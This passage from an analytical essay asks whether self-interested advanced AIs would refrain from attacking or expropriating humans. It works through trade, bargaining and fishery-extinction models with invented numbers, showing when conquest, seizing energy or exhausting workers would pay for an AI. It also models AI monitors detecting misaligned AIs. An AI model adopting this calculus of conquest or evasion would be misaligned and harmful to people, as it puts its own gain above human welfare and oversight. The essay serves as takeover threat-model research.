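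The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the traders are patient enough. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1−δ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994 per trade. With one trade a day, this holds only if the AI cannot earn more than about 24 per cent a year elsewhere. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 per cent. An AI that could earn more would attack, however many trades lay ahead. The outcome depends on how large the yearly gains from trade are compared with the prize for winning a war. At a return of 5 per cent, the gains would have to be about 238 a year to outweigh a prize of 5,000. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would make gains of that size easier to reach.

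Trade doesn't remove the danger that both sides attack out of fear. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. If peaceful trade would bring each side 6,000, it is worth the risk only when the chance of an attack is below one half. If it would bring 15,000, it is worth the risk even when that chance is 90 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think law can also help by giving both sides a shared expectation of what the other will do.

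Once an AI owns property, a court can take it away, so fines and other penalties begin to work. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. Copying and self-improvement could quickly upset the balance of power, and privacy would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength.

The human evidence cited for this view is encouraging. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. But the Israeli trial tested how a financial stake changes voters' attitudes, and much of the other evidence is correlational. In none of these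 cases could one party defeat the other at will and then do the other's work itself.

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs of that kind. They call an AI "high-power" if it could reliably overpower humanity, and they accept that such an AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. They expect less powerful AIs to dominate in the short and medium term. They also think a superintelligence might still gain from trade, so intelligence alone may not make an AI an exception. But Thompson's later games start with an AI that no government can punish, which is the case where their argument is weakest.

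### Why an AI might obey the law

In August 2024, Barnett (2024) wrote in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about an early version of the article, that the article matched many of his thoughts. He made his own case the same year in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Barnett thinks conflict comes less from differences in what agents want than from the incentives they face. People also want different things, but they mostly live in peace because their institutions make fraud and violence poor ways to get them.

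Barnett's example is a paperclip-maker of roughly human ability. If it robs or attacks people, they may shut it down, which would end its paperclip-making. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy wire or finished paperclips openly and get more of them than it could through crime. He excludes AIs that want to steal or do harm for its own sake, which he expects to be rare. The freedom he proposes also has limits. An AI might have the right to own a factory, for instance, but not to kill anyone.

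Barnett's case is strongest for an AI that has a lot to lose. Suppose that its lawful business is worth 100 units, that a crime would bring it 10 more, and that it would lose both if caught. The AI would gain on average from the crime only if the chance of being caught were below about 9 per cent. If the AI owned nothing and expected to be deleted anyway, any chance of success would make the crime worthwhile.

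By the same arithmetic, his argument depends heavily on the police. If the AI were clever enough to cut its chance of being caught to 5 per cent, its lawful business would have to be worth at least 190 units to keep it honest. Owning property gives the AI a reason to obey the law when someone is watching, but if a crime were profitable and hard to trace, it would gain by keeping its property and committing the crime too.

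Barnett replies that societies adapt. When people find a new way to benefit from cheating, as students did by handing in essays written by ChatGPT, institutions can change their rules until it no longer benefits them. He thinks that people learned most of their cooperative habits through this kind of trial and error, and that AIs facing the same problems would have reason to adopt similar habits. But many people also obey the law because they would be ashamed to break it, which greatly reduces the need for policing. A self-interested AI would need a practical reason to obey every time. People would also have to change their rules faster than AIs found ways around them, and keep control of the legislatures and courts while AIs grew richer.

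### What people would have to sell

Repeated trade requires that people still have something AIs want. People could sell land and minerals, but each parcel only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail in the long run if human labour lost its value to AIs.

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that people could have well-paid work even if AIs were better at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a rich country trades with a poor one that is less productive in every industry. Comparative advantage depends on what a producer gives up by doing one job instead of another.

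Take an AI that wants research and needs its servers repaired. With invented numbers, a day's work produces one of these:

| | Research | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 100 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better than people at both research and repairs. But it gives up 10 units of research for every repair it does, while a person gives up only 1. Suppose the AI can produce 1,000 units of research a day with all its computing, and needs 50 repairs a day. If it does the repairs itself, they take half its computing, leaving it with 500 units of research. If it hires 50 people to do one repair each and pays them 4 units of research per repair, it produces 1,000, pays out 200 and keeps 800. The 50 people get 200 units instead of the 50 they could have produced on their own. Any price between 1 and 10 units per repair leaves both sides better off.

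Salib and Goldstein give a similar example of an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It hires people to look after its servers and pays them with a vaccine formula. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a better use for its computing than looking after servers. Greater intelligence wouldn't end the trade, because it would also make each hour of computing more valuable. The AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but the copies need chips to run on. People don't run on chips, so hiring them leaves the chips free for finding primes.

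Smith makes an exception for cases where energy can be turned into computing, because people need energy too. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a day could instead run 0.2 units of computing, which would produce 20 units of research. A repair is worth at most 10 units to the AI, so no worker could earn enough to outbid the AI for that energy, and workers would lose out as Britain's horses did. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

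Losing the value of one's labour is a different danger from losing one's property. In a market with secure property, a family that owned a solar farm could use the electricity they needed and sell the rest at a high price, even if nobody wanted to hire them. People with only their labour to sell would be in trouble. Owning the farm would not protect the family if the AI could take it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, made this the centre of his reply in 2024. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage and gives his own example, in which two countries gain by trading hot dogs and buns. But he argues that the principle only compares trade with no trade and assumes that both parties will still be there, whereas the stronger party can also take what the weaker one has. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully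 with the people who lived there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

In the example above, the AI gains 6 units of research a day by hiring a person for 4 instead of doing the repair itself. It could gain 20 by taking the energy that keeps that person alive. Trade is better for it than isolation, and conquest is better still. A patient AI would still gain from conquest, because the energy keeps flowing after the AI has killed its owners. The AI bears the losses from conquest once and gains an extra 14 units every day afterwards. At a return of 5 per cent a year, conquest is worthwhile unless those losses exceed about 21 years of the extra gains.

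Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. He argues that although the Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would have no reason to give up even that. But the AI would also lose very little by leaving that light alone, and even slight human resistance might set it back more than the extra light would help. This would protect people only if they survived until the AI could use the rest of the Sun's output. While the AI was still confined to the Earth, human land and power stations would be a large share of the resources it could reach.

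### How little a settlement can guarantee

The bargaining argument is one possible answer to Yudkowsky. If conquest would bring losses even for the winner, the AI would do better to threaten it and accept part of the land in return for peace. People would survive, but the threat would also determine how much they kept. The table adds two stronger AIs to the earlier example. One has a 98 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side loses only 1 unit. The other has the same chance of winning, but 40 of the 100 units depend on human work and would disappear in a war.

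| | AI gets by fighting | People get by fighting | People's share in a settlement | People's share if both gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with an 80% chance of winning | 70 | 10 | 10 to 30 | 20 |
| Much stronger AI | 97 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Much stronger AI that needs human work | 57.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 42.2 | 21.2 |

When the AI becomes stronger, people's share falls to almost nothing, although a settlement is still better than war for both sides. When the AI also needs human work, the most people could get rises from 3 units to about 42, but the least they might have to accept stays the same, only slightly more than they would have after a war. Dependence gives people something to bargain with but doesn't guarantee that they will bargain well. To get close to 42, they would have to withhold their work together and hold out for longer than the AI could. If the AI could make one credible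 final offer, it would leave them with barely more than 0.2.

People might still live well on a small share of the economy. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, 2 per cent of it would be twice what people had before. But people need food and power every year, including the years before that growth happens, and a bargain made under threat might not leave them enough of either.

Salib and Goldstein come close to this point when they explain why AIs would need the right to sue. They write that if people could destroy AIs at will, human offers would look more like threats than bargains. Likewise, people can trade fairly with AIs only if courts can rule against the strongest AI and make it comply.

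The philosopher David Hume doubted that justice would extend to the powerless. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing against our will, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

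Hume argued that rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. Among rough equals, each person gains from everyone else's restraint. Creatures who can't hurt us have no restraint to offer in return, so they must rely on our compassion. People dealing with an overwhelmingly strong, self-interested AI would be worse off than those creatures, because the AI would have no compassion to appeal to.

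The best reply for Barnett's side is that AIs would need property law among themselves, and this law could also protect people. If a court let one AI seize a farmer's land, other AIs might fear for their own property. But the strong can also apply such rules only among themselves. Europeans had property law at home, yet Hume says they thought themselves so superior to the native peoples of America that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

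Hume's other example is more hopeful. He writes that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in slavery everywhere, but that women can usually break up this alliance and win a share of society's rights. A weaker group may therefore not need to match the strong if it can divide them. People might be able to divide rival AIs in the same way, if some of those AIs gained more from working with people than from joining the others in taking what people own.

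## The view that taking more than is sustainable can be profitable

Olson's settled bandit and Salib and Goldstein's trading AIs hold back for much the same reason: a population that keeps producing is worth more to them than what they could get by depleting it. Fisheries economists once believed that anyone who owned a fish stock outright would preserve it for a similar reason, but this turned out to be false. Whether restraint is profitable depends on how fast the resource grows back.

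An internet forum post, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, uses symbiosis to argue for restraint. It imagines an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow. Such an AI would notice that people supply its electricity, its components and much of its information, so it would protect them, for instance by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The post compares this with farming, in which people used their intelligence to make cattle, pigs and chickens flourish instead of hunting them to extinction.

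A commenter replies that people know they depend on nature but destroy it anyway for short-term gain, as climate change and the current mass extinction show. Many indigenous communities did live in balance with nature, the commenter adds, but societies that didn't outcompeted them, and an AI might conclude that a more ruthless rival would outcompete it too. As for the farm animals, egg producers starve ageing hens to get more eggs from them and grind up male chicks. An AI that managed people this way might breed them to be clever enough to repair it but not clever enough to fight it.

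The hens are an example of sustainable exploitation, which the argument from symbiosis doesn't rule out. Climate change is a more direct challenge to the argument, because it suggests that even self-interested restraint can fail. But nobody owns the atmosphere, so a country that burns coal gets all of the electricity and shares the damage with everyone else. We can't infer from its behaviour what a single owner would do. A defender of the argument could say that one dominant AI would be much more like an owner.

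### An owner who empties the sea

The mathematician Colin Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that a sole owner who knows everything about his fish and cares only about profit may do best by catching all of them. This disproved a claim by Crutchfield and Zellner, who had studied the Pacific halibut fishery. They had concluded in 1962 that a private owner, however impatient, would never let a stock fall below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. In another 1973 paper, Clark used the blue whale as his example. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, credits Clark with the framework for most later work on the subject.

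The simplest version of the model needs only a few quantities. The owner has a stock of N fish in waters that can support at most K, and a small, uncrowded stock grows at a rate r. In a year the stock gains

rN(1 − N/K)

A small stock adds few fish because few are breeding, and a crowded one adds few because food runs short. Growth is fastest at half of K. With r at 5 per cent and K at 100, a stock of 50 adds 1.25 fish a year, which is the largest annual catch the owner can sustain indefinitely.

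Each fish sells for 1 and costs nothing to catch, and the owner can earn a return i by investing the money elsewhere. If he leaves one more fish in the sea, yearly growth changes by r(1 − 2N/K). If he sells it, he earns i. He therefore keeps fishing as long as the money would earn more than the fish, and stops when

r(1 − 2N/K) = i

which gives N = (K/2)(1 − i/r).

At i = 2 per cent, an owner who starts with 100 fish keeps 30 and catches 1.05 a year. He sells 70 fish straight away, and the later catches add 1.05/0.02 = 52.5, for a total of 122.5. Keeping 50 would yield more each year but would be worth only 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 in total, and selling everything would be worth 100. So even this fairly patient owner first takes more than is sustainable, and only then limits his catch to what the stock can replace.

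If i is 5 per cent or more, he keeps none. Fish multiply fastest when few are left, but even then their number grows by only 5 per cent a year, so he does at least as well by selling them. If he can earn 10 per cent elsewhere, selling all 100 brings him 10 a year for ever, while the best sustainable catch brings him 1.25 a year. Even if he also sold the 50 fish he didn't need for that catch and invested the money, his total income would be only 6.25 a year.

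In the opening example, an agent with a return of 5 per cent seemed patient because it preferred taking 40 units a year from people to taking 60 in the first year and a tenth less each year after that. Clark's owner has the same 5 per cent return but leaves no fish. The people could yield 40 units a year for ever, whereas the fish can yield only 1.25. Thompson's patience condition also requires a more patient AI when the sustainable tax is smaller. Knowing that an AI is patient therefore does little to help us predict whether it will take more than is sustainable, unless we also know how quickly people can replace what it takes.

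Clark was writing about animals, so applying his rule to people is an analogy. N would be the productive assets that an AI could take from people, such as farmland, machines, savings and power stations. The growth rate r would be how fast people rebuild those assets, and i would be the return the AI could earn by using them itself. Suppose people can rebuild by at most 5 per cent a year, while factories run by the AI return 20 per cent on the same steel and electricity. By Clark's rule, the AI would take everything, even if it expected to exist for ever.

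### When the last fish are hard to catch

Clark also made his result conditional on the price of a fish exceeding the cost of catching it even when hardly any are left, as Sinn (1982) points out in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*. Many species don't meet this condition, because boats have to search longer as the fish become scarcer.

Clark and De Pree (1979), in *A Simple Linear Model for the Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resources*, build this into the model. If boats search at random for evenly scattered fish, catching one costs c/N, where c is a constant. At a price of 1, the owner now keeps

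N = (K/4)[A + √(A² + 8ci/(rK))], where A = 1 + c/K − i/r

The table applies both rules to the same fish, with c set at 10.

| Return elsewhere, i | Stock kept, no costs | Yearly catch | Stock kept, rising costs | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1.25 | 55 | 1.24 |
| 2% | 30 | 1.05 | 40 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.49 |

When the stock is below 10, each fish costs more to catch than it sells for, so the owner never fishes the stock below that level. Rising costs therefore prevent extinction, but at 10 per cent, less than a sixth of the stock survives. The equivalent for people would be heavy over-extraction followed by long, stable poverty.

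Fishing costs can also raise the discount rate above which extinction is profitable, without ruling extinction out. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes Clark's conclusion that extinction maximises present value whenever the discount rate exceeds twice the population's maximum growth rate, r. In the simplest model, the threshold is r. It doubles if the profit on each fish shrinks in proportion to the stock and reaches zero only when the stock does. A fish left in the sea then adds to later catches and also makes them cheaper, and when the sea is nearly empty each of these benefits provides an annual return of r. If r is 5 per cent, the owner would empty the sea only at a discount rate above 10 per cent, rather than above 5.

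Sinn accepts that fish scattered across an ocean become more expensive to catch as their numbers fall, but he has doubts about animals that gather in one place, like the Peruvian anchovy. A boat that finds a shoal may fill its nets right up to the last catch. Much human wealth is also concentrated. Bank balances sit in a small number of ledgers, much of the electricity comes from large power stations, and most people live in towns. An AI's costs might therefore not rise much as people had less left to take, though robbing farmers in remote valleys might be too much trouble.

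Economists still dispute how often a real owner would choose extinction. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton used evidence from fisheries in *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007) to argue that the most profitable stock is larger than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila disagreed in their 2010 article, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*. A comment on that article maintains that extermination cannot be assumed to be the owner's best strategy, even for a slow-growing species and a much higher discount rate.

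Clark and his colleagues answered that whether extinction is profitable in their critics' model depends on how much the catch grows when the amount of fishing and the number of fish both double. If the catch more than doubles, extinction is never profitable. Otherwise, it is profitable under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. The critics themselves estimated that the catch exactly doubles in one fishery. Both sides agree that costs can protect a stock, but they disagree about how often costs are high enough to do so.

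The history of the bowhead whale supports the critics. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay studied the early Dutch whaling industry and the extinction of the eastern Arctic bowhead. They found that rules designed purely to maximise profit could have saved the whales and made the whalers richer. Without such rules, a ship that spared a whale left it for the next ship to kill.

### Rivals and deadlines

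When agents share a resource, over-extraction can be profitable for even the most patient of them. Suppose ten AIs take from the same population, and each expects to get a tenth of anything it leaves. If one of them leaves people 10 units of seed and tools, which grow to 10.5 units by next year, it will collect 1.05. Taking the 10 units now is far better, even for an AI that values next year as much as this year.

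Clark reached the same conclusion in his book *Mathematical Bioeconomics*. As *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* explains, he showed that harvesters with open access reduce a stock to the level an owner with an infinite discount rate would choose. In the table's example with rising costs, that level is 10, below which nobody can make money by taking more.

Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argues that whether a population survives at that level depends entirely on how the smallest population that can sustain itself compares with the smallest one worth exploiting. If fish need at least 15 of their kind to breed successfully and boats can make money until only 10 are left, the fish die out. Human communities have minimums too, such as the number of technicians needed to keep an electricity grid running.

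Rival AIs could agree on quotas and punish any AI that broke them. Patience would help, since a patient AI has more to lose if the agreement collapses. But each AI would have to see what the others were taking. Experiments give some idea of how well AI agents share resources.

A known end date can have the same effect on a sole owner. Suppose the owner who keeps 30 fish at a return of 2 per cent has a lease with ten years to run. Any fish he leaves behind will be worth nothing to him, so he takes the usual 1.05 a year and then catches all 30 just before he goes. If his boats can catch only 5 fish a year, he has to start nearly seven years before the lease ends. In Clark and De Pree's general solution, the owner moves to his preferred stock as fast as he can, stays there, and then moves as fast as he can to whatever stock he must leave at the end. Even a perfectly patient owner, who would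 keep 50 fish in the middle years, would catch them all before the lease ended if it was profitable to do so.

Deadlines also weaken people's threat to leave. In the last year of Thompson's rivals game, an AI would take everything, because people could not punish it the year after. People who saw this coming would leave before that year began. The AI would then lose nothing by robbing them one year earlier, so they would have to leave earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the AI would have no motive for restraint even in the first.

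An AI might have such a date if its developer had announced when a successor would replace it. If it knew only that the arrangement might end, the effect would be milder. For an AI that earns 5 per cent elsewhere, a 10 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will end has the same effect as a discount rate of nearly 17 per cent. In Clark's model without costs, an owner with that discount rate would sell every fish. The agent in the opening example would still prefer 40 units a year to the shrinking stream, since its preference switches only at a discount rate of 20 per cent.

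### Mistakes, and people who can be replaced

Some harvesters intend to stop in time but fail to. Suppose the owner has 50 fish, which can sustain a catch of 1.25 a year, but he believes they can sustain 1.5. If he takes 1.5 every year, the stock needs about 38 years to fall from 50 to 40, which is slow enough to look like a run of bad luck. The smaller stock adds fewer fish each year, so the decline speeds up, and the last 10 fish disappear in about eight years.

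Struben lists misread growth curves and delayed information among the common problems of managing limited resources. He also cites experiments by Moxnes in which people managing fisheries and reindeer kept overexploiting them, even though they didn't share the resource with anyone.

A mistake that depletes a stock can make extinction the best policy from then on. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) consider an owner whose benefit doesn't rise in proportion to the harvest, for example because a large harvest lowers the price. They find that even if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is the best policy only when the owner starts with a small stock. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper adds a minimum viable stock and finds that extinction is then the best policy at any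 discount rate if the starting stock is small enough.

A fish stock below the minimum size it needs to survive will die out anyway, so its owner may as well sell the remaining fish. A stock just above the minimum would take so long to rebuild that selling it may also be more profitable than waiting. Similarly, if an AI damaged human society by accident, repairing it might no longer be worthwhile for the AI. A large and prosperous population would therefore be better protected than one that had already suffered.

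Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, thinks the danger of making mistakes like these is itself a reason for a superintelligence to show restraint. An AI runs on parts that can break and relies on suppliers it doesn't fully understand, so it may be extremely gentle with people to avoid killing itself by accident. In a comment on the essay, Aaro Salosensaari describes how the same ignorance could lead an AI to wreck the economy. It might believe it could run everything a chip factory requires more efficiently than the existing economy does, act on that belief, and fail. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, answers Neyer that the AI is "not a total idiot" and won't destroy a power station before it has built a better source of energy.

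Neyer's argument works when the AI knows that it is ignorant, but less well when the AI is confident and wrong, as Salosensaari describes. An AI that leaves a margin of safety also gives up some gain every year, so a self-interested one would leave only as large a margin as it expected to be worth the loss.

An AI can also keep humanity productive overall while using up particular people. Suppose two towns each have 100 units of wealth that the AI could seize at no cost. One can rebuild at up to 20 per cent a year and the other at up to 4 per cent. If the AI can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, under Clark's rule it would leave 37.5 units in the first town, where it would collect about 4.7 units a year, and nothing in the second. Olson's encompassing interest gives a ruler a stake in total output, but total output can be high without any particular town surviving.

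The same can happen to individual workers. Suppose a worker with enough food and rest produces 6 units a year for an AI throughout a long career. Driven to exhaustion, the same worker produces 11 units a year for three years and then can't work at all. The AI gains an extra 15 units over those three years, so exhausting workers is profitable whenever finding and training a replacement takes fewer than 15 units. Unskilled workers would be in the most danger because they are the easiest to replace. Struben describes a similar pattern in resource management, where efficient exploitation of one resource moves the problem on to the next.

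### How people differ from fish

People produce more when somebody invests in them, and this is probably the best reply to the analogy. Clark's owner has to accept the natural growth rate, but an AI could raise the rate for people, much as Olson's bandit does by building canals. Suppose it raised r from 5 to 20 per cent, while it still earned 5 per cent elsewhere and could take things at no cost. It would leave people with 37.5 units instead of nothing. The 62.5 units it took at once and the 4.7 it took every year afterwards would together be worth about 156, compared with 100 from taking everything. It would therefore spend up to 56 units on the improvement.

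The reply fails if the AI has a better investment than people. If its own factories returned 25 per cent, it would leave people nothing even if their growth rate, r, were 20 per cent. That rate also depends on what people expect. Unlike fish, which breed at the same rate whether or not a trawler is coming, people will build less if they doubt an AI's promises, as the subjects of Olson's autocrat do. If their doubts brought r back down from 20 to 5 per cent, an AI earning 5 per cent elsewhere would again do best by taking everything.

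People can also hide things and refuse to work, which raises the cost of taking from them. In the table, an owner who earns 10 per cent elsewhere keeps a stock of 16 when c is 10, but would keep 40 if c were 30. Such resistance could therefore leave people with more than twice as much, although an AI that watched them closely could lower its costs again.

Hobson notes that badly treated people cause trouble, which he takes as a reason for an AI to use robots instead. Richard Ngo, another commenter on Neyer's essay, observes that many rulers who needed cheap labour got it by enslaving people rather than by treating them gently.

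Another difference is that Clark's owner can sell his whole stock in a day, while nobody can collect a lifetime of work that quickly. An AI that kills a miner gets none of the zinc he would have dug, and overworking him brings forward only some of his future work.

Property offers less protection. Suppose that people would produce 100 units a year without the AI's tax, that the AI collects 25 of them, as it does in the tax model when ε is 1, and that people's land, buildings and machines are worth 500. If people could produce nothing without these things, the AI would gain 500 units now by taking them and lose 25 a year. It would come out ahead if it could earn more than 5 per cent a year on the 500. An AI that depended on the engineers at a chip plant would have good reason to keep them alive and working, but it could still take the farms and power stations of people whose work it didn't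 need.

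## The view that restraint ends when the dependence ends

Every argument for restraint so far has relied on people supplying something the AI needs. Olson's bandit needs farmers to tax, and Thompson's AI needs someone to mine zinc. Mohseni concludes that no partnership based on exchange can survive once that need disappears. If AIs keep becoming more independent, people will eventually do well only if the AIs value human welfare for its own sake.

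Biology offers some precedents. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which their ancestors acquired as partners and which still do work the cells need. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way of doing that work and lost its mitochondrion, much as most working horses disappeared once people had tractors. Very unequal partnerships can last if the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Mohseni points out that people who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid this outcome.

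### How independent is too independent

Mohseni's model has one unit of resources, which people and the AI divide between them. People get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The result depends on four quantities:

- θ, the AI's independence, is again the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people.
- x̄, the sustaining share, is the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
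- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the output that people could make the AI lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. For now, let it be zero.

The share of resources people need, x_h, depends on how productive AI makes the resources they hold. Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share people hold and s is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, people held everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI triples that productivity, s is 3, and people reach the same welfare when 3x = 1. So x_h is one third, and people could give up two-thirds of the world's resources without being worse off than before AI.

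Now consider a self-interested AI that achieves κ units of its goal with each unit of resources. If it took everything and did without people, it would achieve κθ. If it leaves them at least the sustaining share, it works at full productivity and achieves κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the relationship only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

People gain only if x is greater than x_h, and x can't be less than x̄. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

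θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

When x_h is one third and x̄ is 0.05, both sides can gain until the AI is two-thirds independent. At θ = 0.4, for example, both are better off whenever people's share is between 33 and 60 per cent. At θ = 0.7, the AI could achieve 70 per cent of its maximum alone, but at most 67 per cent if it left people the third they need.

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the condition. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable achieves a thousand times more both with people's help and without it. Greater intelligence therefore ends the partnership only if it also makes the AI need people less.

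The condition also gives some support to optimists. If AI made human resources ten times more productive, people would need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before, and both sides could gain until the AI was 90 per cent independent. If it made them a hundred times more productive, people would need only 1 per cent, but the limit would be 95 per cent, because the AI would still have to leave them the sustaining share of 5 per cent to keep their help. But when the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), people add nothing, so it loses by leaving them anything.

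Mohseni uses the same condition to answer the argument from comparative advantage. If people can still do useful work for an AI, θ is below 1, but their work must also be worth more than the share they need. Rival AIs bidding for people's help could raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, because above that even the winning bidder would do better alone.

People who have nothing to offer an AI may still be able to threaten it. If γ is above zero, the AI will accept a share that restores people to their pre-AI baseline only if x_h < 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would leave people their third only if they could destroy more than a third of what it could produce. The ability to destroy 50 units would be enough against an AI that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000, because 50 is only a twentieth of that output. People would keep the same protection only if their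 ability to do damage grew as fast as the AI's productive capacity. An AI that left people alone only because it feared them would also prefer a world without them.

### Why people can lose out much earlier

The condition shows when a good bargain is possible, but the two sides may agree on a worse one. To predict the outcome, Mohseni uses a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. In the version Mohseni uses, the AI's gain has weight p and people's gain has weight 1 − p. The bargaining power p covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI welfare.

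An AI with almost all the bargaining power leaves people the larger of the sustaining share and a share just enough to match their disagreement point. Both can be well below the pre-AI baseline, even if the AI depends on people completely.

Mohseni illustrates the transition with a scenario in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, as does the harm people would suffer in a conflict. The table applies his formulas to a self-interested AI, with s = 3 and x̄ = 0.05.

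| AI's independence, θ | AI's bargaining power, p | People's share | People's welfare (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 71% | 140 |
| 19% | 0.42 | 49% | 122 |
| 34% | 0.59 | 33% | 100 |
| 55% | 0.75 | 18% | 67 |
| 67% | 0.82 | 12% | 48 |
| 91% | 0.96 | 5% | 22 |

Mutual benefit ends when the AI is only about 34 per cent independent, although it remains possible up to roughly twice that level. At 34 per cent, the AI would still lose two-thirds of its productivity without people, but it bargains well enough to keep most of what cooperation produces. In the last row, people get only the sustaining share, which is the purest form of sustainable exploitation. Once the AI is more than 95 per cent independent, it no longer gains by giving them even that, so bargaining fails and people's welfare falls below a tenth of what it was before AI.

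These dates depend heavily on the path Mohseni chose, in which the AI's bargaining power rises fastest at the start. If that power stayed at 0.15 while everything else changed as before, people would remain above their baseline until the AI was about 60 per cent independent. Human bargaining strength could therefore matter as much as dependence during much of the transition.

He also tried 16,384 combinations of seven parameters. A mutually beneficial division existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but bargaining with a self-interested AI produced one in only 36.8 per cent. The figure was 99.6 per cent where the AI's independence, bargaining power and capacity for harm were all low, and 4.1 per cent where all three were high. Mohseni warns that these figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters. They show that the outcome varies widely within a single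 model.

The model also assumes, rather than proves, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

### How much alignment would have to replace it

If exchange no longer protects people, an AI will leave them a good share only if it cares about them. Let α be the AI's alignment, from 0 to 1, so that its payoff is (1−α) times its own goal plus α times human welfare. Suppose that it is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. Giving people a little more costs it (1−α)κ per unit and gains it αu′(x), where u′(x) is the extra welfare people get per unit. It keeps giving until the cost exceeds the gain, so people end up above their pre-AI baseline only if

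α > κ/(κ + u′(x_h))

With s at 3, u′(x_h) is about 1.1, and the required alignment is 0.48 when κ is 1, 0.90 when it is 10, and 0.99 when it is 100. The exact figures mean little because they change with the units used for the two payoffs. Mohseni claims that the requirement approaches perfect alignment as κ grows, whatever the units.

This depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, the worth of an extra unit of resources to it, relative to its worth to people, grows without limit. The premise may be false. When he repeated his calculations for goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required an alignment of 0.9 or more, whereas 42 per cent of combinations had before. Rising human productivity would also help. If s grew as fast as κ, the formula would never require an alignment above about 0.73.

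Keeping AIs aligned could be difficult too, because an AI that gives resources to people has less left to expand with. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, and aligned ones give people a third. Misaligned AIs will spread unless penalties take more than a third of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them, each one caught must lose more than two-thirds of its resources.

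If the monitors are themselves AIs, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread among them. With a 90 per cent chance of detection at first and a penalty of half an AI's resources, misaligned AIs die out if they start below about 26 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Promises the AI makes while it still needs people

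People who expect to lose their leverage might use it early by getting the AI to promise them a fair share forever. Fearon's work on war explains why such a promise can fail even when both sides would prefer it to fighting.

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units a year to divide for two years. A war would destroy 20 units a year and give the winner everything else in both years. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but their chance will fall to 5 per cent by next year.

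If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units a year, or 128 over the two years. If they wait, they can get at most 24 units next year, because the AI could expect 76 from a war and won't accept less. Even if the AI lets them have all 100 units this year, they end up with only 124, so they fight now.

An agreement to give people 70 units each year would have been better for everyone. People would get 140 instead of 128, and the AI 60 instead of 32. But the AI will be stronger next year, and it would have no reason to accept 30 units when it could expect 76 from a war. People can foresee this, so they can't rely on its promise.

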